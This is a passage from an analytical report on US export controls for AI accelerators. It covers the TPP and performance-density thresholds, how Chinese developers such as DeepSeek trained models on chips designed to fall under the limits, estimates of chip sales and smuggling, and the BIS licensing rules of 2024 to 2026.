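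Which chip is cheapest also depends on the model. StepFun calculated the theoretical cost of writing answers on several chips and found the H20 cheapest for Qwen3 235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the H800 cheapest for DeepSeek-V3. The difference comes from the models' attention mechanisms, which relate each new token to the earlier ones. According to *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, with 8,000 tokens of context, DeepSeek-V3's attention performs about 510 operations for every byte it reads from the KV cache, far above the H20's ridge point of 74. Qwen3's performs about 32, well below the ridge point.

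Developers can also change a model to suit the chip. Meng and Pan, who work at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, modified the attention mechanism of a DeepSeek model to do less arithmetic per byte. On eight H20-3e chips, this raised output by 22% to 35% with the same number of users, although the chips' measured specifications had not changed. The modified model scored almost the same as the original on eight standard tests but was markedly worse at predicting ordinary text.

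### Designing the best legal chip

Benchmarks cover only existing chips, but the chips that could be built matter just as much for a rule. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) identifies which chip features the American rules limit and searches for designs that comply. Compared with a restricted chip, the optimised designs were 4% faster at reading prompts and 27% faster at writing answers.

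The difference between the two gains fits the roofline model. The rules cap arithmetic, which limits prompt reading, so designers have little room to speed up that step. The rules don't cap memory, so designers can put more money and silicon into it. The chips and workloads are modelled, and the gains would shrink if software used real chips as poorly as Chen's tests suggest. Still, the search implies that other designers who focused on memory would arrive at something similar to the H20.

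### Four-bit numbers

Multiplying speed by bit length gave the A100 the same score at every length from 1 to 32 bits. The scores are less consistent across bit lengths for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300.

IFP's server figures imply that one B300 does 4,500 trillion dense operations a second at 8 bits and 13,500 trillion at 4 bits. Halving the length triples the speed, so the TPP rises from 36,000 to 54,000, and the higher figure is the one that counts. The H200 has no 4-bit arithmetic and scores 15,832 at 8 bits. How far ahead the B300 really is depends on whether the buyer can use the shorter numbers:

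| Comparison | B300's lead over the H200 |
|---|---|
| Both chips use 8-bit arithmetic | 2.3 times |
| TPP, with each chip's best format | 3.4 times |
| The B300 uses 4-bit arithmetic with no loss of quality | 6.8 times |

TPP falls between the two realistic cases. IFP reported in December 2025 that no flagship model was known to have exploited Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed in training, so it compared chips mainly at 8 bits. Training at 4 bits is promising, though. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained in a 4-bit format on 10 trillion tokens, with results close to those of an 8-bit version.

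Shorter number formats have so far increased inference speed by less than they increase peak speed. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) tested longer and shorter formats on another Blackwell product. The shorter formats raised prompt reading from 18,471 to 26,156 tokens a second per chip (42%) and writing from 9,087 to 13,386 (47%). The hardware's peak speed doubles when the format is shortened from 8 bits to 4. Some of the measured gain came from shortening the attention calculation from 16 bits to 8.

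Older chips can get part of the benefit by storing weights in 4 bits and converting them to 8 for the arithmetic, as LMSYS did on the H20. In the worked example, this would halve the model to 35 gigabytes and cut the H20's time per token from 17.5 milliseconds to 8.8, while its TPP would stay at 2,368.

### What density measures

No study in this literature has tested whether performance density predicts speed, and it would be an odd choice of predictor. The H20 has a lower performance density than the L4 (2.9 versus 6.6), but a higher TPP and 13 times the memory bandwidth. The L4 needed a licence for China, while the H20 did not.

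BIS introduced performance density to stop buyers from assembling many small, efficient chips, and the measure should be judged mainly on whether it does that. Packages of several dies are a good test because a maker can decide late how many dies to sell together. Nvidia moved its data-centre chips to this design with Blackwell. The rumoured B30A, which President Trump declined to approve for China, would have offered about half the B300's performance at about half the price. Both chips would have the same density, so a density limit would apply equally to both. IFP estimated that a training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s, which suggests that TPP alone would have understated the danger of the B30A by rating it at half the B300's level.

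Density is also a rough guide to running costs when it reflects the age of the manufacturing process. In IFP's figures, a server with eight V100s draws 3.5 kilowatts and does a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second. A server with eight H200s does eight times as many on 10.2 kilowatts, so each operation takes a little over a third of the energy. But a chip's density can be low for other reasons, such as the disabled arithmetic circuits on the H20.

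A chip's performance also depends on its design, not just its manufacturing process. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) cites work by the engineers Davies and Sankaralingam, who estimated that moving from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one speeds up language models by at most 2.9 times. Specialised 12-nanometre designs could outperform general-purpose 7-nanometre designs by 2.5 times on inference and 2.2 times on training. If these figures are right, a clever design can make up for most of the manufacturing lead that performance density is supposed to indicate.

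The area in the formula is better understood as a measure of how much silicon a chip uses. An H20 uses as much logic silicon as an H100 but delivers 15% of the arithmetic. That silicon is scarce. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports that demand for the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, was three times what the company could supply, and that high-bandwidth memory and packaging were also sold out. The density limit makes a seller of legal chips use more of these resources for each unit of arithmetic.

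Some of this cost reaches the buyer. IFP's two reports put the H20 at about $11,500 and the price of an H200 offered to Chinese customers at about $27,000:

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per 1,000 TPP | $4,860 | $1,710 |
| Price per terabyte a second of memory bandwidth | $2,880 | $5,630 |

The comparison is approximate because the prices come from different dates and include whatever margin Nvidia could get. On these figures, buying H20s nearly triples the cost of arithmetic for a company that wants to train models, but cuts the cost of memory bandwidth by about half for one that mainly needs bandwidth.

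### The case for a crude measure

If export controls instead limited a chip's result on a standard AI task, that result would depend on software, which keeps improving after the sale. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that new software alone raised one Blackwell system's output by 2.1 to 2.6 times within months of the model's release, with the same model and number format. According to SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4*, one software release made the B200 up to 1.8 times as fast with few users but only 1.03 times as fast with 64. LMSYS raised the H20's output from 320 to 703 tokens a second per chip through a series of changes in software and number formats.

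If the limit were on benchmark results, a chip could be legal when shipped and exceed the limit months later. BIS would also have to choose a model, a prompt length, a number of users and an acceptable delay. Ant Group's H20s produced from 423 to 714 tokens a second per chip, depending on how quickly the company had promised to answer. A seller could also pass the test by submitting a chip with poor software and improving the software later. TPP avoids these problems because an exporter calculates it from the chip's design.

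*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) defends imperfect limits by arguing that the October 2023 definition appears to have covered the chips that mattered, because buyers who had been getting round the rules legally turned to smuggling. This holds for arithmetic but less well for memory bandwidth. IFP estimated that about 1.46 million H20s and 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s would be in use worldwide by the end of 2025. By that estimate, the H20s supplied about 6% of the group's 8-bit arithmetic but between a quarter and a third of its memory bandwidth.

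Officials can check memory bandwidth too, so the need for a checkable figure does not explain why BIS left memory out. Bandwidth is on the data sheet next to peak speed and does not depend on software, and the two numbers are enough to draw a chip's roofline. BIS later used memory bandwidth in some of its rules.

Ning and Wentzlaff propose that export rules also limit a chip's architecture. They compared how widely performance varied among designs when a rule specified only theoretical arithmetic speed and when it also constrained architectural features. In the best case, adding the architectural constraints made the spread 42.4 times narrower, so the legal figures predicted a chip's performance much better. They also suggest classifying chips by physical features instead of by whether the maker designs or markets them for data centres, and specifying gaming chips that are inherently poor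 at AI. An exporter could check such features as objectively as TPP, but more detailed rules would need revising more often as designs changed.

A simpler proposal appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would regulate any cluster of chips exceeding 16 H100s in either computing capacity or total memory (1,280 gigabytes). A buyer would need 107 H20s to cross the threshold by TPP, but only 14 by memory. An "or" test like this closes the gap that allowed H20 exports, but it also covers machines with plenty of memory that would be slow at training.

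## What Chinese developers did with chips under the limits

The best-documented use of a chip designed around the limits is the training of DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days with every chip running. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model beat the other open models of the time and came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models.

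Nvidia gave the H800 slower links because of the October 2022 test, so we can learn little from V3 about TPP and performance density. DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s, which the 2023 limits did not cover, to match the cluster's peak arithmetic speed.

### How DeepSeek worked around the slower links

V3 has a mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token uses only eight of them, plus a separate one that every token uses. Each token therefore needs only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights. This reduces the arithmetic but means the chips must exchange more data, because DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating.

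The eight chips inside a server exchange data over the H800's slowed NVLink at 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, of which about 160 is usable. Servers exchange data with each other over InfiniBand, a data-centre network, at about 50 gigabytes a second per chip.

DeepSeek's engineers trained the model without tensor parallelism, a common method in which several chips split each large multiplication and combine the results at every layer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes the method as inefficient when NVLink bandwidth is limited. Dropping it meant each chip had to hold more data, so the engineers saved memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

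DeepSeek also wrote a training schedule called DualPipe, which lets a chip process one batch of data while sending and receiving another. Most of the transfer time then overlaps with computation, but each chip has to keep two copies of its share of the weights. Moving the data also occupied up to 20 of each H800's 132 processor blocks, which could otherwise have done arithmetic.

The engineers also changed the model, restricting the choice of experts so that each token goes to at most four servers. A chip sends one copy of the token to each server over InfiniBand, and NVLink carries it to the right chips within that server. This halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic, from eight copies of each token to four.

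Some of these choices, which DeepSeek presents as adaptations to the H800, would also have made sense on an H100. The restriction on experts reduces traffic on InfiniBand, which Nvidia had not slowed. Nvidia's standard H100 server also has the eight InfiniBand cards that DeepSeek describes as compensation for the slower NVLink. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications on 8-bit numbers to save time, and American developers had the same reason to do so. Giving up tensor parallelism is the clearest sacrifice DeepSeek made because of the slower links.

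The cluster ran at about 39% to 44% of its peak 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts the operations. DeepSeek has not published results from training V3 on H100s, so outsiders cannot tell how much the slower links lengthened training. The slowdown was evidently small enough for the company to train a very large model in two months.

Links between chips also limit how fast one user gets an answer. DeepSeek calculates a theoretical maximum for V3 of 67 tokens a second on chips joined by InfiniBand and about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips with much faster links. Slower links reduce total output less, because a server can work for many users at once. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek's H800s generate an average of 1,850 tokens a second each.

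### What the $5.6 million covers

Commentators often quote $5.6 million as the cost of DeepSeek's V3. The company reached this figure by multiplying its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nearly all the hours (2.664 million) went to the main training run. Another 119,000 went to teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 to the final tuning.

DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the cluster, because it covers only rent for one run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, assumes an H100 cost $25,000 in early 2023. At that price, 2,048 chips would have cost about $51 million before servers and networking. Matching their peak arithmetic performance would have taken about 13,700 H20s, which would have cost nearly $160 million at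 $11,500 each.

The final tuning also drew on DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models, and the 5,000 hours presumably do not include the time used to develop them. The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the successful run with everything already worked out, but we can't infer from it how many chips a company needs to reach that point.

### How many chips Nvidia sold under the limits

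Nvidia does not publish unit sales for each chip, so researchers have to estimate them. Epoch AI works from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' notes and press coverage, as it explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Its estimate for A800s in the first quarter of 2023 is 29,250, with a range of roughly 22,000 to 38,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up Epoch's figures for each chip and converts them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on peak 8-bit arithmetic:

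| Chip | Units sold to China | H100-equivalents | Approximate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | $1.5 billion |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | $2.9 billion |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | $18 billion |

The revenue figures for the A800 and H800 are rough estimates that multiply the number of chips by Epoch's assumed prices of $12,000 for an A800 and $25,000 for an H100. The H20 figure is Epoch's estimate of Chinese imports in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

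Nvidia's accounts support part of the H20 total. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, all made before the US government required a licence on 9 April. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. If the $18 billion is right, about a quarter of all H20 sales to China came in roughly the last ten weeks before the licence requirement. Buyers may have been stocking up ahead of an expected ban, although demand for AI chips was rising anyway.

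Nvidia sold no H20s to China-based customers in the next quarter, according to *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations, but the stock fell* (Paoli, 2025). In November 2026, Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China (*Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, secwatch.observer, 2026).

A very different count, from the market researcher IDC, puts Nvidia's 2025 shipments to China at about 2.2 million cards, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Reuters. At around $12,000 each, the $4.6 billion of H20 sales comes to fewer than 400,000 chips, so most of IDC's cards must have been other products, perhaps including weaker models.

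The choice of unit affects the estimate even more than the chip count does. ChinaTalk acknowledges that H100-equivalents understate the H20's value for inference. The H20s sold to China count as 224,000 H100-equivalents, but they match nearly 1.8 million H100s by memory bandwidth.

### What "Whack-a-Chip" tested

In November 2024, Gupta and colleagues argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that export controls on hardware are futile. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese technology company Tencent had just released with its training code. They worked out which chips Tencent had used by reading its documentation and code, and ran no tests on H20s or any other chip.

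Gupta and colleagues used the code to rule out some candidates. It calls a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, and it uses a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation. It also has chips in different servers read each other's memory directly, which Nvidia permits only on data-centre products. That leaves the A100, the H100, the H20 and a few others, and the researchers say the code cannot narrow the list further.

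The evidence that Tencent used the H20 is a statement in its own documentation, which is probably true. A Chinese company has an obvious reason to name a legal chip, but Tencent had openly named the A100 as the chip behind an earlier image model, so it does not seem to have been hiding its hardware.

If Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, then Hunyuan-Large, unlike DeepSeek-V3, is evidence that a strong model can be trained on a chip below the October 2023 limits. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a mixture-of-experts design, shorter number formats, the H20's large memory, and software that splits a model across many chips. They do not report how many H20s Tencent used, for how long, or at what cost. A company with enough H20s can train almost any model eventually, so we cannot infer from Hunyuan-Large how much the limits slowed Tencent down or raised its costs.

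They argue that lowering the TPP limits would be futile for reasons beyond this case. Besides relying on better software, Chinese companies can stockpile chips before a rule takes effect, buy smuggled ones or rent chips from cloud companies. Chipmakers will also keep designing products just below whatever limit BIS sets. Lower limits would leave these options open, they write, and cost American companies a great deal.

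The argument about software is strong if the aim is to keep China from ever reaching a given level of AI, because a fixed limit on chips only delays China until software makes up the difference. It is much weaker if the aim is to stay ahead, because American developers can use the same software on faster chips. The techniques that Gupta and colleagues list were standard in American laboratories too. Smuggling and renting get round the enforcement and scope of the rules, and would exist wherever BIS put the threshold. People have a reason to smuggle chips only if the legal ones do not meet their needs.

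As an alternative, Gupta and colleagues propose that the US government identify harmful uses of AI, set benchmarks for them, and train models on constrained hardware to see how far a foreign developer could get. Training those models would also directly test their own claim.

### Signs that the limits did hold developers back

DeepSeek reported a chip shortage. The network it built for V3 could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but the company installed only a little over 2,000. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* attributes this to "policy and regulatory constraints" without identifying the policy. It was probably the October 2023 rule, which stopped further sales of H800s, though the separate control on supercomputers could also have played a part. The same paper lists Alibaba and ByteDance, along with Google, Meta and xAI, among companies with clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips,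 so the shortage did not affect every Chinese developer equally.

The prices paid for smuggled chips also suggest that sub-threshold chips and good software were not an adequate substitute for restricted chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers paid these premiums even though they got no support from Nvidia. During the roughly three months when the H20 was unavailable in 2025, smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, and the most sought-after was the B200, from what was then Nvidia's newest generation.

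After the US government moved to allow H200 sales, Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips by January 2026, according to IFP. Those chips would have more than doubled the computing power that ChinaTalk counts inside China. Reported orders can be inflated because customers who expect rationing ask for more than they need, but the number suggests large unmet demand.

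Estimates of total AI computing power show a wide gap between the United States and China. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. IFP calculated that with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. That figure describes a hypothetical scenario, and IFP's reports are critical of chip exports. The controls are not the only cause of the gap, because American cloud companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones and would probably have had the larger share without the controls.

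A gap in chips also does not necessarily produce an equal gap in models. DeepSeek calculates that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for the largest version of Llama 3.1, made by the American company Meta. Yet V3 scored better than other open models in DeepSeek's tests. Meta could buy any chip, so in this comparison a better design mattered more than better access to hardware. But DeepSeek published its design, so Meta and every other American developer could copy it.

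### Several causes at once

A strong Chinese model can owe its quality to chips bought before a rule, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, Chinese-made chips or better algorithms, as well as to chips under the limits. ChinaTalk has estimated the computing power available from each kind of supply, in H100-equivalents. The last column gives the records that would settle each figure:

| Supply | Median | 90% range | Records needed |
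|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales by chip, buyer and delivery date |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Serial numbers checked in data centres |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Production counts and measured speeds |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Cloud companies' customer records |

The A800s, H800s and H20s in the earlier table add up to about 378,000 H100-equivalents, or 13% of the total. A Chinese company that trains a model today may well be using other chips, in which case the result would not be evidence about the thresholds.

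Stockpiles make the timing hard to interpret. The legal total includes nearly 200,000 A100s, which ChinaTalk thinks Chinese customers bought before any limits existed. These chips and the H800s from 2023 keep working for years after a rule stops their sale, so a limit might have its full effect only when the old chips wear out or become too slow to be worth running.

Estimates of chip smuggling depend largely on guesses about how much went undetected. Epoch AI collected allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that investigators had uncovered about a quarter of all such shipments, with a possible range of 10% to 80%. It made a second estimate from the number of resellers in China and their typical sales. Its combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 alone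 from 240,000 to 312,000 after one criminal case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

Rented computing is the largest category and the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, but none would say. It doubts that Chinese developers can use foreign data centres for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such distances. This doubt seems too cautious, since a developer can run the whole job inside one foreign data centre. BIS did not begin restricting this kind of access until November 2026.

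Estimates of Chinese production conflict. IFP expected up to one million H200-class imports to give China about four times as much computing power as its own factories could produce in 2026, which implies domestic output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimate of 904,000 covers several years, but most of it is Huawei chips made since early 2024. Both estimates can be right only if output is falling or if many of the earlier chips contained parts made abroad. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds.

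ChinaTalk's companion article of the same title instead estimates how much computing power China would need to train and run its models. It reaches the same total, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement is only limited support for the figure, because the result depends on the share of China's chips in use at any moment. The article assumes 20%, within a range of 10% to 30%, and each percentage point changes the result by about 186,000 H100-equivalents.

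The Chinese government has also restricted imports. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China limited them, according to Epoch AI. In early 2026 Nvidia reportedly paused production of H200s for China while it waited for Beijing's approval. Low sales since mid-2025 are therefore poor evidence of how much the American limits restrict sales.

To learn how developers used their chips, researchers would need a log of every large training run, even if they had complete supply records. The log would have to list the type and number of chips, their location, their purchase date and how many hours they ran. It would also have to include failed runs and runs that a company shrank or cancelled for lack of chips. Runs shrunk or cancelled for that reason are the most direct evidence that a limit worked, but they are also the least likely to become public. DeepSeek has disclosed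 the chip type, number and hours for one successful run.

Researchers could answer part of the question without Chinese records. A laboratory with both H800s and H100s could train the same model on each for a few days, tuning the software separately for the two chips, and measure how much the H800's slower links hold back training. The same test with H20s would show how many more chips and how much more money and time training takes under the 2023 limits.

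## Later limits on memory bandwidth, licensed sales and total computing power

BIS kept the October 2023 thresholds for TPP and performance density, and later added limits on memory, which those thresholds don't measure. It also began to use TPP to decide how strictly officials review a licence application, how many chips a seller may ship to China, and how much computing power a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies.

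### Memory sold separately and memory on the H20

In December 2024 BIS added paragraph c to 3A090 to cover high-bandwidth memory, which it described in the rule's abstract as "important for advanced computing". A sale to China needs a licence if the bandwidth of a memory stack, divided by the area the stack occupies, is more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre.

Each of the H100's five stacks moves about 670 gigabytes a second and occupies roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 6 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Ordinary graphics memory stays well below 1. The limit falls in the wide gap between the two, so a manufacturer would have to slow an H100-class stack by two-thirds to get under it, whereas slowing the A100 by 4% would have been enough to get it under the 2022 limit.

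Two of the three big manufacturers of this memory, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean, so BIS had to control goods made abroad. It issued new foreign direct product rules together with the new controls (Holland & Knight, 2024). Paragraph c mainly hurt Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which need separate stacks for their own accelerators. It did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company that could no longer buy a stack freely could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory.

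The government closed this gap in April 2025 by letter, the method it had used with Nvidia and AMD in August 2022. Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia mentioned neither TPP nor performance density when it described the requirement, and the H20 was still outside 3A090 on those measures.

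BIS did not publish general thresholds to go with the letters. According to press reports, Intel told its Chinese customers that a chip would need a licence if its memory bandwidth was 1,400 gigabytes a second or more, its interconnect bandwidth was 1,100 or more, or the two together came to 1,700 or more. The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the memory limit. Its interconnect bandwidth, 900 gigabytes a second for NVLink plus 128 for PCIe, would have been below the interconnect limit.

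By August 2025, about four months after the memory limit, Nvidia was reportedly preparing another card for China, the RTX 6000D. It used graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory, and its memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second was 0.1% below the reported limit. Nvidia had also designed earlier chips to stay within the limits on links and arithmetic.

### The ceilings for case-by-case review

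Until January 2026, an exporter who applied to sell China a data-centre chip covered by paragraph a of 3A090 faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some of these applications. To qualify, the chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory and includes high-bandwidth memory.

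| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review of a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| B30A (rumoured) | About 27,000 | About 4,000 | Presumption of denial |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is about a quarter below both ceilings, and the MI325X is much closer to them. AMD's rounded speed of 1.3 petaflops for dense 16-bit arithmetic gives a TPP of 20,800, and its more exact 1,307 teraflops gives about 20,900, less than 1% below the TPP ceiling. BIS probably based that ceiling on AMD's chip, as it had based the 2022 limit on the A100.

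A chip must be below both ceilings to get the milder review, so lowering only one figure is not enough. Lowering one figure was enough to escape the October 2022 controls. The 3A090 thresholds still determine whether a seller needs a licence. The new ceilings affect only how BIS reviews the application, and BIS can still refuse an H200 sale that meets every condition.

When Intel and Biren adapted their chips in 2022 and 2023, they had to guess whether "all inputs and outputs" included PCIe. BIS now defines interconnect bandwidth to include "connections over a system peripheral bus", which covers PCIe, and to exclude traffic between chips in the same package. An exporter must count all other traffic with DRAM as memory bandwidth, wherever the memory is located.

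If a processor reaches memory over an interconnect and the exporter counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, it does not count towards the 6,500 limit on memory bandwidth. BIS requires exporters to report interconnect bandwidth but does not cap it. A designer could in principle keep the measured memory bandwidth low by connecting extra memory through a fast interconnect. The chip would lose some speed, and the other conditions make a special design for China unattractive.

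The milder review covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere and for chips shipped to China directly from another country. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would therefore have a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

### Why a chip made only for China fails the conditions

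The exporter must show that the computing power it ships to China is no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product. BIS measures both amounts in aggregate TPP, from the product's US launch to the date of the application. For a single product, this gives the same result as counting chips. If a company had shipped 1,000,000 H200s (15.8 billion TPP) to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 (7.9 billion TPP) to China.

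The cap is half of US sales, so a chip with no American buyers could not be sold to China under it. This would rule out the H20, even though it does arithmetic at only about 15% of the H200's speed. The cap also reduces the benefit of designing a chip to score just below a limit. Half of a B300 would exceed the ceiling of 21,000 because of its 4-bit speed, but its score at 8 bits would be only 18,000. Nvidia could slow down the 4-bit circuits to bring the chip under the ceiling. It would then have to sell two of the slowed chips to Americans for every one it sold to China, and few American data centres would want them at close to full price.

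BIS's summary of the rule limits the policy to chips "commercially available in the United States at the time of publication", which was 15 January 2026. The amended regulations contain the cap on volume but not that date. A chip launched in the United States in March 2026 would therefore seem to qualify under the regulations but not under the summary. The difference may not matter much while officials decide each case, because they can reject a newer chip anyway.

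The cap would have limited the largest orders. IFP reported Chinese orders for more than two million H200s, and filling them under the cap would require American sales of more than four million. IFP estimates that only about 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s together were in use worldwide at the end of 2025. But the cap rises with American sales and applies to each product separately, so a buyer could add H100s and MI325Xs to its H200s.

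The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, and that making chips for China will not divert factory capacity from products for the United States. This requirement may be harder to meet than the cap. IFP reported that demand for the most advanced production was about three times what TSMC could supply, so nearly any new batch of chips would displace another. An exporter could certify this most easily for chips it had already made.

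Other conditions concern the customer. The exporter has to:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and that no military user will get remote access to them
- describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for checking its own customers
- list any intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places
- where the buyer rents out the chips, verify that nobody will pass the weights of a model trained on them to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS

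These conditions bring back the problem of verifying users, which chip limits were supposed to avoid. An American exporter has little means of checking who logs in to a server in Shenzhen. BIS says it will confirm the accuracy of the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate".

### What a laboratory can check

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must test a sample of the chips and confirm their TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in the package. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial interest in the exporter or the buyer. It chooses the sample itself. BIS can withdraw its approval from a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

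BIS had previously relied on the exporter's calculation and the maker's published figures for TPP and performance density. TPP is a theoretical maximum, so no program can measure it directly, but a laboratory can read the clock speed, count the working processor blocks and run large multiplications to see whether the chip exceeds its declared peak. BIS asks the laboratory to confirm that each figure is "at or below" the one in the application. A chip slower than declared would pass, which makes sense because BIS is worried about undeclared speed.

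The tests would catch faster chips shipped under a false label. They are less useful against chips with disabled circuits that someone could later turn back on, unless the laboratory looks for such circuits. The tests end before the chips reach the buyer, so they cannot show how the chips are used.

The chips, most of which come from Taiwan, pass through the United States for testing. This route let the US government collect a 25% tariff on the sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

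### The dispute over the H200 and what Nvidia sold

BIS defended the new policy by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial case in an April 2026 podcast, saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". According to Technopolis News, opponents wanted to limit the computing power of Chinese laboratories and preserve the American lead.

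The two sides disagree mainly about whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Chinese developers bought H200s instead of Huawei's chips, Huawei would have less revenue and fewer users to help it improve its products. If Huawei sold everything it could make anyway, each H200 would add to China's total computing power. IFP's estimates favour the critics, because they put Chinese output in 2026 at only about a quarter of the computing power a million H200s would provide, and a shortage that large would leave China little reason to let its own chips go unsold.

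Sales started slowly. The Chinese government had been blocking imports, and the first deliveries, to ByteDance and its rival Tencent, had arrived by August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. (American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.)

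In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products of the H200's generation to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Huang's resignation, said the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

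At IFP's price of about $27,000, the $2.4 billion would have bought roughly 89,000 H200s. The number would be lower if the revenue included servers or networking equipment. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the quarter, and 89,000 chips would be about 4% of the two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. The cap on volume is very unlikely to have limited the number sold.

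Even so, 89,000 H200s are a lot of computing power for China, about a third of the annual output that IFP's figures imply for Chinese factories. They have about one and a half times the total TPP of the H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter to April 2025, for about half the money. The sales ended too soon to show whether they took customers from Huawei.

### Counting transistors at the factory

Factories rely on their customers to tell them a chip's TPP. This became an urgent problem in 2024, when analysts found dies made by TSMC in Huawei's AI chips, although Huawei was on the Entity List. A Chinese design company had apparently ordered the dies.

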